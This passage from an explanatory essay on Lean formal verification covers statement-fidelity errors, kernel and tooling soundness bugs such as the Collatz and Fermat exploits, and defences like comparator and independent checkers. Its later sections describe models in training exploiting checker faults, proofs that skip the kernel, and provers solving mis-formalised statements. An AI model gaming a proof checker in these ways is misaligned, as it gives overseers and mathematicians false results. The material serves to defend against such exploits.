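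This is evidence that a formal reward can improve reasoning in ordinary language on unfamiliar problems, but these puzzles differ from mathematical proofs. They usually ask whether a conclusion is true, false or uncertain, so a guess is right about a third of the time and a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. They also state all their premises, so they don't test whether a model will cite a theorem that doesn't exist, as can happen in a research proof.

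*Do Large Language Models Excel in Complex Logical Reasoning with Formal Language?* (2025) found that another 7-billion-parameter model improved by 3 to 17 points across several ways of writing out its reasoning when its training data included formal languages. However, the model learned by imitating examples, without rewards based on a kernel's checks. The gains were largest when the training and test problems were of the same kind.

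Researchers have studied transfer from prose to Lean more than the reverse. *MA-LoT* (2025) trains a model on long chains of reasoning in ordinary language and then on Lean proofs with explanatory comments, so that it learns to reason at length before it writes Lean. *Leanabell-Prover* (2025) notes that DeepSeek-R1 could solve all the problems in one set in ordinary language, while Lean proofs remained much harder for models. This imperfect transfer is a reason not to assume that skill in Lean carries over automatically to prose.

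Strong prose proofs are not evidence of transfer, because they can have other causes. DeepSeekMath-V2 learned to write its Olympiad solutions from model judges, without a kernel. A model can also write good Lean proofs while its prose is unreliable. In the week that Fable wrote Buzzard's Lean file, Buzzard learned of a false claim in an exposition Fable had helped write. This is only an anecdote, since the two tasks were different, but Lean had checked only the file.

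To test this directly, developers would train two copies of the same model on the same problems with the same amount of computing, one on kernel verdicts and the other on final answers. Both copies would then write prose proofs of new theorems, and mathematicians would count the false steps without knowing which copy wrote each proof. The test would also have to record how often each copy declined to answer, since a model can reduce its errors by attempting fewer proofs. *LeanPRM* (2026) tries to improve prose more directly by using Lean to supervise the model that checks natural-language proofs.

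## How can a checked proof establish the wrong statement?

A kernel checks only whether a proof establishes the formal statement, and this limit applies both when developers use its verdict in training and when readers rely on it afterwards. Statement fidelity is whether the formal statement means the same thing as the informal claim. If it doesn't, Lean can accept a valid proof of a claim that nobody intended to prove.

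### Three small theorems

On paper, no real number x satisfies 1/x = 0. Lean accepts this proof that one does (`ℝ` is the type of real numbers):

```
theorem recip_zero : ∃ x : ℝ, 1 / x = 0 :=
  ⟨0, by simp⟩
```

Lean with Mathlib can prove `∃ x : ℝ, 1 / x = 0` by taking x = 0. Division in Lean must return a value for every pair of real numbers, and Mathlib sets 1/0 to 0. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, call this a junk value and note that Rocq and Isabelle follow the same convention. The convention causes no contradiction, because rules such as (1/x)·x = 1 require x ≠ 0. But an author who means the ordinary claim has to write `∃ x : ℝ, x ≠ 0 ∧ 1 / x = 0`, which Lean can refute.

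Subtraction of natural numbers has a similar convention. There is no natural number −1, so in Lean 0 − 1 is 0:

```
theorem pred_self : ∃ n : Nat, n - 1 = n :=
  ⟨0, rfl⟩
```

Here `rfl` makes Lean compute both sides and compare them. The convention can also make a true claim false. The rule a − b + b = a fails for a = 2 and b = 5, because Lean computes 2 − 5 as 0 and then adds 5. The author can avoid both problems by using integers.

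The last example uses no odd conventions (`%` gives the remainder after division):

```
theorem very_large (n : Nat) (h1 : n % 2 = 0) (h2 : n % 4 = 1) :
    n > 1000 := by omega
```

According to the theorem, every even number that leaves remainder 1 on division by 4 is greater than 1,000. No such number exists, because a number that leaves remainder 1 on division by 4 is odd. The theorem is therefore true only because it applies to no numbers. `omega` proves it by finding the contradiction in the conditions, from which any conclusion follows.

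None of these proofs contains a `sorry` or a new axiom, so `#print axioms` gives no warning about any of them.

### Definitions, assumptions and conclusions

Mistakes in real formalisations are usually better hidden. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes Google DeepMind's public repository of 7,559 Lean statements, 1,642 of them open research problems, and sorts the 291 faulty statements that its contributors had fixed:

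| Kind of mistake | Fixes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A hypothesis, quantifier or connective differs from the source | 140 | 48% |
| A Lean type or operation behaves differently from what the author expected | 103 | 35% |
| The source relies on a convention that it does not state | 23 | 8% |
| The claim changed as later writers repeated it | 15 | 5% |
| Lean groups the symbols differently from what the author expected | 9 | 3% |
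| The source itself is mistaken | 1 | 0.3% |

(Someone else's count of the repository's fixes, in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), is 511.)

A wrong definition affects every theorem that uses it. One contributor tried to define polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, such as 3x + 1, by requiring the coefficient of xⁱ to be odd for every natural number i. In Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every i, and those above its degree are 0, which is even. No polynomial met the definition, so any theorem about all such polynomials would have been vacuously true.

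A formal statement can be wrong because it omits an assumption that mathematicians take for granted. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." The empty set is compact and has no maximum, so the Lean version is false unless it says that the set is nonempty. *h1*, the paper on the prover of that name, reports a more serious case in a variant of the four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which concerns smooth manifolds. Mathematicians normally require a manifold to be Hausdorff, meaning that any two distinct points have neighbourhoods that don't overlap. The Lean definition omitted this requirement, and someone has since proved in Lean that the old statement has a counterexample.

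A mistranslated conclusion can also make the sentence about maxima trivial. The conclusion should be that some x in the set satisfies f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y. If a translator swaps the quantifiers, the conclusion becomes that for every y there is some x with f(y) ≤ f(x), which is always true because x can equal y. *The Faithfulness Gap* reports that current translation systems accept the correct version, the one without "nonempty" and the one with swapped quantifiers.

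Several small faults can combine to make a formal statement wrong. *Maestro* (2026), which describes a system that tries to refute statements as well as prove them, gives an example from PutnamBench. The problem is to prove that f(1/2) is irrational, where f is a power series whose coefficients are all 0 or 1 and f(2/3) = 3/2. The Lean version writes f(1/2) as `f 1/2`, which Lean reads as f(1)/2. Infinitely many of the coefficients must be 1, because a finite sum of powers of 2/3 has a power of 3 as its denominator and can't equal 3/2. The sum for f(1) therefore diverges. Lean gives divergent sums the junk value 0, so f(1)/2 is 0, which is rational, and the formal statement is false.

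A faithful translation can still produce the wrong formal statement if the source misstates the problem. Erdős problem 728 is to find numbers a, b and n such that a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!, where a and b are both larger than εn and a + b is larger than n + C log n. Taking a = b = n makes the two products identical and, for small ε and large n, meets the other conditions. The source had left out an upper limit on a + b, which the problem needs to be interesting.

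### The Riemann Hypothesis on the Lean forum

For a complex number s with real part greater than 1, the Riemann zeta function ζ(s) is the sum of 1/nˢ over all positive integers n. The function extends to every other complex number except 1. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the Riemann Hypothesis is the claim that all its other zeros have real part 1/2.

In April 2025, Bridger Logan announced on the Lean community's forum that a year's work had produced a formalisation of the hypothesis in 17 modules, which compiled and contained no `sorry`. The thread, *Lean Formalization of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Logan, 2025), shows how experts took it apart. David Loeffler replied within four hours. The file's final line did not prove anything, because it was a definition of a proposition. Lean accepts such definitions whether or not the proposition is true, as it accepts this one:

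```
def sum_is_five : Prop := 2 + 2 = 5
```

The proposition also differed from the Riemann Hypothesis. It was that certain numbers with real part 1/2 are zeros of ζ, which is already known for some numbers. The hypothesis is that all nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2. Similarly, showing that 2 is an even prime does not show that it is the only one. The code leading up to the claim declared axioms wherever the mathematics was hard. Loeffler also noted that line 30 could not have compiled with any version of Mathlib. He and Mario Carneiro suspected that a language model had written the file.

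Logan conceded these faults and posted a rebuilt version the same day. Another member looked in what seemed to be the latest file and found a theorem with the right name, but its statement was just `True`. Lean can prove `True` in one word, and a theorem's name doesn't affect its statement.

Five months later, a second claim had no new axioms and no gaps, according to its announcement. In the thread *Request build/review* (Washburn, 2025), Robin Arnez pointed out that its theorem `RH` was mathematically trivial and applied only to functions with a certain symmetry between s and 1 − s. The zeta function doesn't have that symmetry, since ζ(−2) = 0 but ζ(3) is about 1.2, so the theorem would not apply to it even if Lean accepted every line.

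Mathlib has its own statement of the hypothesis, which Loeffler wrote. With the letters changed and the conditions written as implications, it looks like this:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ z : ℂ, riemannZeta z = 0 →
    (¬∃ k : ℕ, z = -2 * (k + 1)) → z ≠ 1 → z.re = 1 / 2
```

`RiemannHypothesis` states that every complex number z where ζ is zero, other than −2, −4 and so on, has real part 1/2. (The `k + 1` is there because Lean's natural numbers start at 0.) This is also only a definition, but nobody presents it as a proof. A proof would be a theorem whose statement is `RiemannHypothesis`.

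The first version also had a fault, as it did not exclude s = 1, where ζ is undefined in ordinary mathematics but must have a value in Lean. Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed that if Lean's value for ζ(1) were 0, then 1 would count as a zero with the wrong real part, and the formal hypothesis would be trivially false. Nobody had chosen this value; it followed from Mathlib's construction of ζ, which subtracts the term 1/(1 − s). At s = 1 this term becomes 1/0, which Lean evaluates as 0, and later steps turn what remains into a value for ζ(1). Loeffler and Stoll calculated that value as (γ − log 4π)/2, or about −0.98, where γ is Euler's constant. They then proved in Lean that it isn't zero, so the first version had been correct by luck.

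### How often are formal statements wrong?

Several teams have audited collections of formal statements that people had written or corrected by hand:

- *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) reviewed both halves of miniF2F, the set of contest problems on which OpenAI tested its curriculum.
- *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) corrected ProofNet, another benchmark, in three rounds of reading, proof attempts and automatic searches for counterexamples.
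- *Formal Conjectures* reports an audit of 100 of the repository's statements that were not open problems.
- The team behind the *Annals of Mathematics* dataset formalised and reviewed 50 theorems by hand, then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol look for mistakes.

The table also includes the corrections to PutnamBench that Logical Intelligence made for its Aleph prover.

| Collection | Statements | Found faulty |
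|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | 488 | about 40% |
| ProofNet | 371 | 118 (32%) |
| *Annals* theorems | 50 | 11 (22%) |
| Formal Conjectures sample | 100 | 14 (14%) |
| PutnamBench | 672 | 28 (4%) |

The teams used different standards, and each figure includes only the faults that somebody found. The *Annals* audit also found seven papers whose theorems were false as printed because they lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one.

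Only some faults make a benchmark easier. Of the 14 faults in the Formal Conjectures sample, seven shifted the meaning slightly but left a problem at least as hard, four made the statement unprovable, and three weakened the claim. *Maestro* reports disproofs of 22 statements across five benchmarks, including two in PutnamBench. In miniF2F, by contrast, most of the formal problems were simpler than the originals. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025) found that the Lean versions of at least three Olympiad problems in miniF2F were weaker than the originals or did not match them. Corrected editions exist, but according to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), papers rarely record which edition they used, so two scores on "miniF2F" may refer to different statements.

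Provers also tend to solve faulty statements first. Suppose a collection of 1,000 open problems contains 30 that were weakened in translation. If a prover solves half of the weakened ones and 1 per cent of the rest, it produces 15 proofs of the wrong statement and about 10 of the right one, so about 60 per cent of its apparent discoveries are spurious. Similarly, when the maintainers of Formal Conjectures inspect proofs and disproofs from AlphaProof and similar systems, they mostly find faulty statements. Loeffler and Stoll warn that mathematicians might believe an AI system had settled a conjecture when it had only exploited an oversight in an uninteresting corner case.

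Researchers have also begun to measure how faithfully models translate mathematics into Lean. The usual score is the compile rate, the share of translations that Lean accepts as well formed. *MathAtlas* (2026) points out that this rate does not measure fidelity, and counts a translation as correct only if it compiles and has the same meaning as the source.

*FaithformBench* (2026) tests translators without needing a correct translation to compare with. It takes reasoning steps that people have marked as valid and alters each one so that it is probably wrong. The translator formalises both versions, and a prover tries to prove each one. A faithful translator should produce a provable statement from the valid step and an unprovable one from the altered step. If the prover often succeeds on altered steps, the translator is silently correcting errors, as LeanSide did with its students' missing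 transposes. If the prover often fails on valid steps, the translator may be introducing errors, though a weak prover would give the same result.

### Erdős problem 124

In November 2025, Harmonic's Aristotle proved a statement of Erdős problem 124 from the Formal Conjectures repository. In the forum thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), Buzzard first replied that someone who knew the problem should confirm that the statement was right. Thomas Bloom, who runs the database of Erdős problems, confirmed that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked this question in two problem collections from 1997.

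Erdős and three co-authors had asked a harder version of the problem in a 1996 paper, and Aristotle's proof appeared to have no bearing on it. The later, easier version that Aristotle proved leaves out a hypothesis, and Bloom thought Erdős might have written it down wrongly. Bloom considered the easier version about as hard as a competition problem and doubted that anyone had thought about it seriously. The Lean statement also had an unintended extra assumption, but Aristotle's proof never used it, so the proof still worked after the assumption was removed.

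The formal statement therefore matched a sentence that Erdős published, though perhaps not the question he had in mind. Problem 480 was a clearer failure, because Aristotle found a trivial proof that relied on an error in the formalisation, according to a post by the mathematician John Baez.

One ambiguous word can produce several formal problems. Erdős Problem 741 concerns the density of a set, which can mean exact, upper or lower density. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, report that AlphaProof Nexus disproved the statement for exact density and proved it for upper density, while the version for lower density remains open. By their count, the system resolved nine formal statements from seven Erdős problems, but they consider only four of those problems unambiguously resolved.

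### Remedies and how they fail

Hermes checked formal statements by translating them back into English. This catches a missing hypothesis if the translation omits it too, but it can miss faults that look right in both languages. For example, a model may well translate `f 1/2`, which means f(1)/2, as f(1/2). Similarly, the formal version of "some real x has 1/x = 0" comes back as the same English sentence, which doesn't mention that the proof system makes it true by defining 1/0 as 0.

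A model can also compare the two statements directly. *Fyan* (2026) tested such an audit on 300 pairs of statements. After rechecking the benchmark's labels under a stricter criterion, its team reclassified 56 formal statements as unfaithful, which brought the total to 206. The audit missed 46 of these. In every case, the model had recorded the difference but treated it as a harmless conversion. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) proposes matching the statements phrase by phrase, because a single overall verdict doesn't show which expressions correspond or which conventions the judge assumed.

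Testing definitions on known cases works well. Trying to prove that 3x + 1 has only odd coefficients would have shown that the definition was wrong. Formal Conjectures includes 2,144 such test statements. These tests cover only the cases that someone thinks of, and a definition can be right for small examples but wrong for others.

Running a prover on the statement finds some faults that nobody anticipated. ProofNet examined DeepSeek-Prover's proofs for signs that the prover had exploited faults missed in the manual reading. Warning signs include a quick proof of a famous open problem, or a proof of its negation from an extreme case such as n = 0. This check only works if the prover succeeds, so it misses statements that are weaker than intended but still too hard for the prover.

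A more demanding check is to have two people formalise the claim separately and prove in Lean that their versions are equivalent, a proof the kernel can verify. Gomes and Kontorovich had stated the Riemann Hypothesis in Lean using η(s) = 1 − 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ − …, which equals (1 − 2¹⁻ˢ)ζ(s), instead of ζ(s) itself. A proof that their version and Mathlib's are equivalent would be good evidence that both are correct, but Loeffler and Stoll had not attempted one. Two versions can also be equivalent because they share a mistake, such as the missing upper limit in problem 728 or a wrong definition taken from the same library.

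Authors can also check a formalization by deriving known consequences from it. Mathlib contains proofs that its ζ satisfies ζ(2) = π²/6 and has the expected symmetry and product formula. Only one smooth complex function on all numbers except 1 agrees with the original sum, so the right theorems can identify ζ everywhere except at 1, where the first version of the hypothesis had its weak spot. For a conjecture, authors can use this check to find a statement that is too weak to imply what it should, but not one that is too strong, because a false statement implies everything.

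Expert reviewers find errors of every kind, but they have to know both the subject and Lean. The 11 faulty *Annals* statements had already passed a manual review. People also review every contribution to Formal Conjectures, but the repository still needed hundreds of fixes. The problem at s = 1 was discovered only after Buzzard had posted about the work on Twitter.

If someone other than the prover sets the formal statement in advance, a model or an enthusiastic author can't adjust the claim to fit the proof. For FrontierMath Erdős, Adamczewski and Bloom took 50 of their 68 conjectures from the Formal Conjectures repository, and Bloom reviewed machine translations of the other 18. A submission must prove the identical statement, and a separate tool checks that it does. Researchers have also confirmed new results against statements already in the repository, including a counterexample to the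 Jacobian conjecture, an old question about polynomial maps. OpenAI used a statement from the repository for its disputed result on fluid equations.

A formal statement fixed in advance may still be wrong, and some statements can't be completely fixed in advance because the solver has to supply an answer. If the question is "Which numbers n have property P?", a solver can answer "the set of all n with property P" and prove it immediately. *Formal Conjectures* notes that Lean can check whether an answer leads to a valid proof, but not whether the answer is mathematically meaningful. *h1* did not count such outputs as solutions.

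### Reading one statement instead of a proof

Improving the kernel would not remove this problem, because a kernel receives only a formal statement and a proof object, not the informal claim. Someone could write a second formal version of the claim for comparison, but they would then have to check whether that version was faithful. Faithfulness also depends partly on what the author meant by a word such as "density", which can't be settled by logic alone.

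A reader still has much less to check than the kernel does. A reader can trust the theorem about even numbers after checking the definition of `IsEven` and the two-line statement, without reading the tactics or lemmas. The statement of the Riemann Hypothesis takes three lines. The proofs behind ζ and related functions run to thousands of lines, but a reader can rely on the theorems that identify the function instead of studying how Mathlib builds it. Similarly, Buzzard could check Fable's long Lean file in minutes because its theorem used only concepts from Mathlib.

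A statement is harder to check when it uses new definitions, because a reader has to check each of them too. In the forum thread *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025), Timothy Chow argued that an average referee would find it very hard to confirm that a Lean theorem matches an arbitrary lemma in a preprint, even with a cooperative author. He suggested starting with famous open problems, where many people can examine one statement. Elliot Glazer thought that Mathlib's `RiemannHypothesis` had already received that scrutiny. Once people have checked a statement, they can use it for any number of proofs. In Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark, five models made 340 attempts on 68 conjectures, and none of those attempts required anyone to reread the statements.

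## Can a model get a false theorem past the checker?

Even if a formal statement is satisfactory, readers still have to trust the software that checks its proof. Bugs in that software have let invalid proofs through. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean file, produced with AI assistance, containing a purported disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. The file contained no `sorry` and Lean's kernel accepted it, but the proof was invalid.

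How careful a reader has to be depends on where the proof came from. Lean's validation guide distinguishes honest proof attempts from possibly malicious ones. An honest author wants a valid proof but may make mistakes or use a buggy tactic. Malicious code is designed to mislead the user, exploit a bug or damage the system. The guide treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious.

This classification applies whether or not a model intends to deceive anyone. In *A better Lean checker*, a thread on the Lean community's forum, Rute (2025) points out that a model in training can find a bug by chance while trying millions of things, and then learn to repeat whatever worked. So a bug that an honest author would never run into may still matter when a model writes the proof.

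### From a file to a verdict

A Lean file is a program. Lean runs the tactics in the file and passes the resulting proof object to the kernel. If the kernel accepts it, Lean adds the theorem to its record of what it has proved, saves that record to disk, and shows a tick in the editor. Each of these steps can go wrong.

| What can go wrong | Main defence |
|---|---|
| The kernel accepts an invalid proof object | Check the proof with a separately written kernel |
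| Code in the file interferes with Lean while it runs | Build the file in isolation, export the proof as plain data and check it elsewhere |
| The proof relies on compiled code that gives a wrong result | List the axioms and allow only the three standard ones |
| A step, or the whole theorem, never reaches the kernel | List the axioms, replay the proof through the kernel and look for the theorem by name |
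| The screen shows a different statement from the one proved | Compare the theorem with a statement written in a separate, trusted file |

### Faults in the kernel

A kernel fault does the most damage because most other checks also use the kernel. If the kernel accepts a proof of `False`, a proposition that should have no proof, a model can use that proof to prove any statement. `#print axioms` does not reveal the fault, since the proof needs no unusual axiom.

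Faults can arise in a kernel's arithmetic. In Lean, every natural number is either 0 or the successor of another natural number, and adding two large numbers by that definition would take a vast number of steps. Kernels therefore use fast built-in routines, and a mistake in one of them can make the kernel accept a false equation. Lean's kernel had an arithmetic fault in 2022 that nanoda, the independent checker written in Rust, did not share. A user who ran both on a proof that exploited the fault would have seen them disagree.

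Rocq has a longer record of bugs. When it was still called Coq, its developers compiled a public list of critical bugs in stable releases since version 8.0. One entry in the list's section on unfixed bugs describes something incorrect that both the kernel and Rocq's separate checker accept. In March 2026, de Moura reported that Claude had helped people find seven bugs in Rocq.

The software company Red Hat registered two soundness faults in Rocq in August 2026, though it is unclear whether they are among those seven. One involves a safety check that an author can switch off inside a module. As Red Hat describes it, Rocq reported that the check was back on after the module ended, but the kernel still accepted terms that the check should have blocked. This led to a proof of `False` without any axioms, so listing the proof's axioms would not have exposed the fault.

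The other fault, according to Red Hat (2026), was in the test that recursive definitions eventually finish. The test missed certain calls between functions defined together, so Rocq accepted a definition that never finishes. One could use that definition to construct a number n equal to its own successor. Subtracting n from both sides of n = n + 1 gives 0 = 1, a contradiction.

### How the Collatz file passed two kernels

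The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure that halves a positive whole number if it is even and otherwise triples it and adds 1. The conjecture is that repeating this procedure always leads to 1.

Kumar's file exploited the way Lean's kernel handled certain nested type definitions. It contained no number that fails to reach 1. The kernel replaces part of such a definition with a simpler auxiliary type, which it then checks. If a parameter of the original did not appear in the auxiliary type, the kernel never checked it, and a badly formed expression in that position could lead to a proof of `False`.

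Lean's developers published a postmortem, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. They explain that Lean's front end, which processes ordinary source code, does check such parameters. Only code that sends a definition directly to the kernel can trigger the bug, so people writing ordinary mathematics would not have encountered it.

On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a small proof of `False` and became the first to report the fault, which had been public for three days. The developers had a fix ready an hour later, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) announced the repaired version the same day.

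A week-old copy of nanoda also accepted the file, for a different reason. It checked the parameter that Lean's kernel skipped, but it did not fully check expressions that extract a component from a structure, and the file had a malformed expression of this kind in that position. Jeremy Chen had independently reported the nanoda fault, which was fixed a week before Gopinathan's report, so a current copy would have rejected the file.

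ammkrn's picture of overlapping circles, in which the checkers must share a fault, does not cover this case. The file passed because each checker had a fault of its own and one expression could exploit both.

How much protection a second checker gives therefore depends on whether anyone is looking for faults. Suppose two checkers each have one unknown fault, and an honest but mistaken proof triggers a given fault by accident once in a million times. If the accidents are independent, such a proof passes both checkers once in a million million times. A determined author, or a model trained on the checkers' verdicts, doesn't pick proofs at random. Suppose instead that each checker has a 10 per cent chance of containing a fault that such an author can find and use. The chance that both do is then 1 per cent, and for three checkers it is 0.1 per cent. Each extra checker still helps, but only by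 a factor of ten. (This assumes that the author can always combine the faults in one file, which won't always be possible.)

Even those figures rely on the checkers' faults being independent, which they often aren't. Carneiro's checker, lean4lean, had the same fault as Lean's kernel because its developers had ported its handling of these type definitions from the kernel. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* describes another program that started as a copy of nanoda's code. Passing both nanoda and a close copy of it hardly counts as two independent checks of a proof.

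According to skybrian's quotations, Kumar thinks it was a coincidence that his file exploited a nanoda fault someone had just reported, but he can't rule out that the model had seen the report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix to Lean's kernel, suggested that models strong enough to find such bugs had recently become available. If the model did use the report, public bug reports can help a model attack anyone who hasn't updated their checker.

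Lean's developers conclude that checking with an independent kernel still works if users keep both programs up to date. This seems right. It also helps that a finished proof doesn't change when the checkers are repaired, so anyone can run the same file through the corrected versions years later. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"* preserves the core of the Collatz file. Lean 4.28.0 accepts the invalid proof, but the current official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean all reject it.

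### Code that interferes with the check

Code in a Lean file, including tactics, can do anything the user's account allows. In the forum thread that Rute started, Niels Voss notes that a file could in theory install a virus, perhaps disguised as a repair to the installation, that makes Lean accept particular proofs. Later checks on the same machine would then be unreliable.

The tool lean4checker protects against milder interference. Lean normally saves its proofs to disk after building a project, and lean4checker reads them back and replays them through the kernel. This exposes any theorem that a program added to Lean's records without a check. It also catches bugs in Lean's record-keeping, such as those that occur when Lean processes several proofs at once. But lean4checker doesn't verify the format of the saved files, so a skilled attacker could defeat it with a deliberately corrupted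 file.

For proofs from untrusted sources, Lean's developers recommend a program called comparator. leanprover's *Comparator* (2025), the program's documentation, describes how it works. The user writes a challenge file that contains the theorem's statement, with `sorry` where the proof should be. The user also lists the axioms that the proof may rely on. The person or model that claims to have a proof supplies a solution file with the same theorem and an actual proof. Comparator then does the following:

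1. It builds both files in a sandbox, which restricts what their code can change on the computer.
2. It exports the results as plain data.
3. It confirms that every definition used in the theorem's statement is the same in both files.
4. It confirms that the proof uses only the permitted axioms.
5. It replays the solution through Lean's kernel, outside the sandbox.

Exporting the proof matters because the exported file contains only definitions, statements and proof objects. It has no tactics or other code to run, so a program reading it only has to interpret the data correctly. People are not meant to read these files. In the forum thread *Lean Kernel Arena* (Breitner, 2026), James Hanson mentions that the export of one basic fact about addition is 572 lines long.

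Comparator's guarantee holds only if the sandbox and the kernel work correctly and the user controls every file except the solution. The user also must not have built the solution earlier, because its code could have altered the challenge file. According to the October 2025 documentation, nobody had independently tested how well comparator resists malicious input.

Two kernel faults from July 2026 show what comparator can and cannot stop. Patrick Hulin found one of them with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's developers released a fix on 22 July. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026) explains that hostile code can use this fault only if it runs in the same process as the kernel. Comparator runs that code and the kernel in separate processes, so the fault did not affect it. The developers also note that code in the same process as the kernel already had cruder ways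 to make Lean accept a bad proof.

The Collatz fault did get past comparator. The fault was in how the kernel treated a particular type definition, and exporting the definition as data did not change that. Lean's guide for version 4.29.0 recommends comparator as the "gold standard" but notes that it used only the official kernel. The developers planned to let users add other kernels. Running an up-to-date nanoda on the exported proof would have caught the Collatz file.

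### Compiled code that disagrees with the logic

Some proofs need calculations that would take the kernel too long. Lean lets an author run such a calculation as compiled code, which is much faster, and accept the result as an axiom. The proof then depends on Lean's compiler being correct, along with any faster replacements that programmers have supplied for library functions.

The kernel uses the original definition of such a function, while the compiled program runs the replacement. Nothing proves that the two always agree. If they differ on some input, an author can prove one answer from the definition and a different answer by running the code, which gives a contradiction.

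In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits reported such a disagreement, which it had found while experimenting with code review using GPT-5.6. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* traces the fault to a function that extracts part of a text string. For a certain extreme input, the function's definition gives the empty string, but its compiled code returned the whole string. This mismatch made possible a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Lean's editor marked with its usual ticks.

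The problem affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. The kernel itself did not cause it. A Lean developer proposed a fix for the unsafe memory handling about 90 minutes after the report, and the team merged it roughly three hours after the report. Another developer removed the remaining disagreement five days later.

Listing the axioms would have exposed this proof. Besides the three standard axioms, the list contained a fourth, which Lean had generated for this theorem when it ran the compiled code. Its name was different from `Lean.trustCompiler`, the name to look for according to the validation guide. A reader or an automated proof-checking script should therefore check that the list contains only the three permitted axioms, instead of searching for one suspicious name.

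Lean's guide regards compiled code as generally trustworthy when a tactic uses it internally for a specific purpose, because the extra code is fixed and people have vetted it. But lean4checker and comparator have no access to the compiler, so they can't check proofs that rely on compiled code. Anyone who wants an independent check has to avoid it altogether.

### Theorems that never reach the kernel

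Rute's thread discusses a bug in Lean, outside the kernel, that came to attention in May 2025 through proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2. Some of the model's proofs appeared to succeed, but because of the bug, Lean had not added their theorems to its record of what it had proved, so the kernel had never checked them.

Rute found this worrying because the proofs used only ordinary tactics, and people had believed that a theorem could skip the kernel only if someone wrote special code for the purpose. These proofs looked rather empty, but he thought a similar bug in a powerful tactic would be almost impossible to notice by reading, because valid proofs that use such a tactic can also be short.

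Replaying the proofs with lean4checker would not have been enough, because it replays only what is in the saved record and can't detect that a theorem is missing. Carneiro remarks in the same thread that a saved file can pass such a check because it is empty. A tool has to look for the expected theorem by name and confirm that its statement is correct, as comparator now does. Two earlier tools, Rob Lewis's autograder and SafeVerify, also did this, but Lean's developers did not officially support them.

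The command that lists axioms, `#print axioms`, has had faults too. Thomas Zhu describes one in Lean 4.19.0, where the command could omit an axiom if an earlier error had kept part of the proof from the kernel. The invalid proof would still have failed a replay, so the fault mattered mainly to people who checked only the list. SafeVerify avoids it by replaying the proof before collecting the axioms.

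A theorem's statement can also look misleading. Lean lets users change what a symbol means, so a file can make "+" between natural numbers stand for multiplication. Rute uses this to prove a theorem that Lean displays as "1 + 0 = 0". The kernel correctly accepts it, because 1 times 0 is 0. Neither lean4checker nor `#print axioms` reports a problem, and the printed statement looks exactly like the false one.

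A proof file can redefine "+" so that its theorem looks like the intended one but means something different. Reading the statement more carefully won't solve this statement fidelity problem. The reader has to write the intended statement in a separate file that the author of the proof can't influence. Comparator then detects that "+" refers to different operations in the two files and rejects the proof.

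### Do models in training exploit these faults?

De Moura says that models in training sometimes try to exploit faults in the checker. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 is the clearest public example of a released model whose proofs depended on such a fault, though how much its training encouraged this is less clear.

GasStationManager, the pseudonymous developer of SafeVerify, argued in Rute's thread that the model had probably learned the trick because training rewards whatever the checker accepts. Chris Bailey, who wrote nanoda, was less sure. He asked whether the bug had seriously harmed the model or had only made its reported results look slightly better. He also found it odd that the model hadn't learned to use such a reliable trick everywhere. They could not settle the question because nobody in the thread had figures for how often the trick occurred in training.

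One possible explanation is that training reinforces exploits mainly on hard problems, where real proofs are rare. Suppose a model finds an exploit in one of every 10,000 attempts on any problem. On an easy theorem that it proves in one of every five attempts, only about one in 2,000 accepted proofs uses the exploit, so training mostly reinforces real proofs. On a hard theorem that it proves in one of every 100,000 attempts, about ten of every eleven accepted proofs use the exploit, so the model learns far more from false proofs than from real ones.

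Models probably find such tricks more often than the public record shows. Rute notes that if a model discovered the setting that turns off the kernel's check, its training would quickly collapse and the developers would not release it. Subtle exploits are more likely to survive until release, because they affect only a small share of the proofs and the developers may not notice them. Rute also mentions AI developers who are surprised to learn that `sorry` has synonyms, presumably because a model had found one. A filter that searches a proof's text for the word `sorry` would miss these synonyms, but a list of the axioms the proof uses would show them.

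During training, the relevant false acceptance rate is that of the whole checking procedure. Even if the kernel never accepts an invalid proof, a program that gives a reward whenever Lean prints no error message may reward one. Developers can fix this by rewarding only proofs that pass checks like comparator's. They can also ban code that interacts directly with the kernel from proof attempts. This ban would have blocked the Collatz file, but not DeepSeek's proofs.

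In 2025, Bailey objected that replaying a proof together with everything it depends on takes too long to do after each of the millions of attempts in a training run. Rute suggested using quick checks most of the time and stricter ones on final results. Developers can also leave a trusted library such as Mathlib out of the replay and check only what the model has added. With both approaches, a model can learn from false proofs for a time, so the stricter checks need to run often enough to catch an exploit before training makes it common.

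### Testing the checkers

Breitner launched the Lean Kernel Arena in January 2026 to test proof checkers against each other. Each checker receives a set of exported proofs, some valid and some invalid, and must accept or reject each one. In his forum thread, Breitner reported that writing the tests had already revealed problems in nanoda and lean4lean. The Arena had five checkers in February and 36 entries by late November, including several versions of the same program.

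The table shows selected results from the Lean Kernel Arena, with the computing time each checker needed for all of Mathlib. At the time, the Arena's tests included 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. A checker may decline a test, for example because it does not support some feature of Lean.

| Checker | Invalid proofs accepted | Valid proofs rejected | Tests declined | Time for Mathlib |
|---|---|---|---|---|
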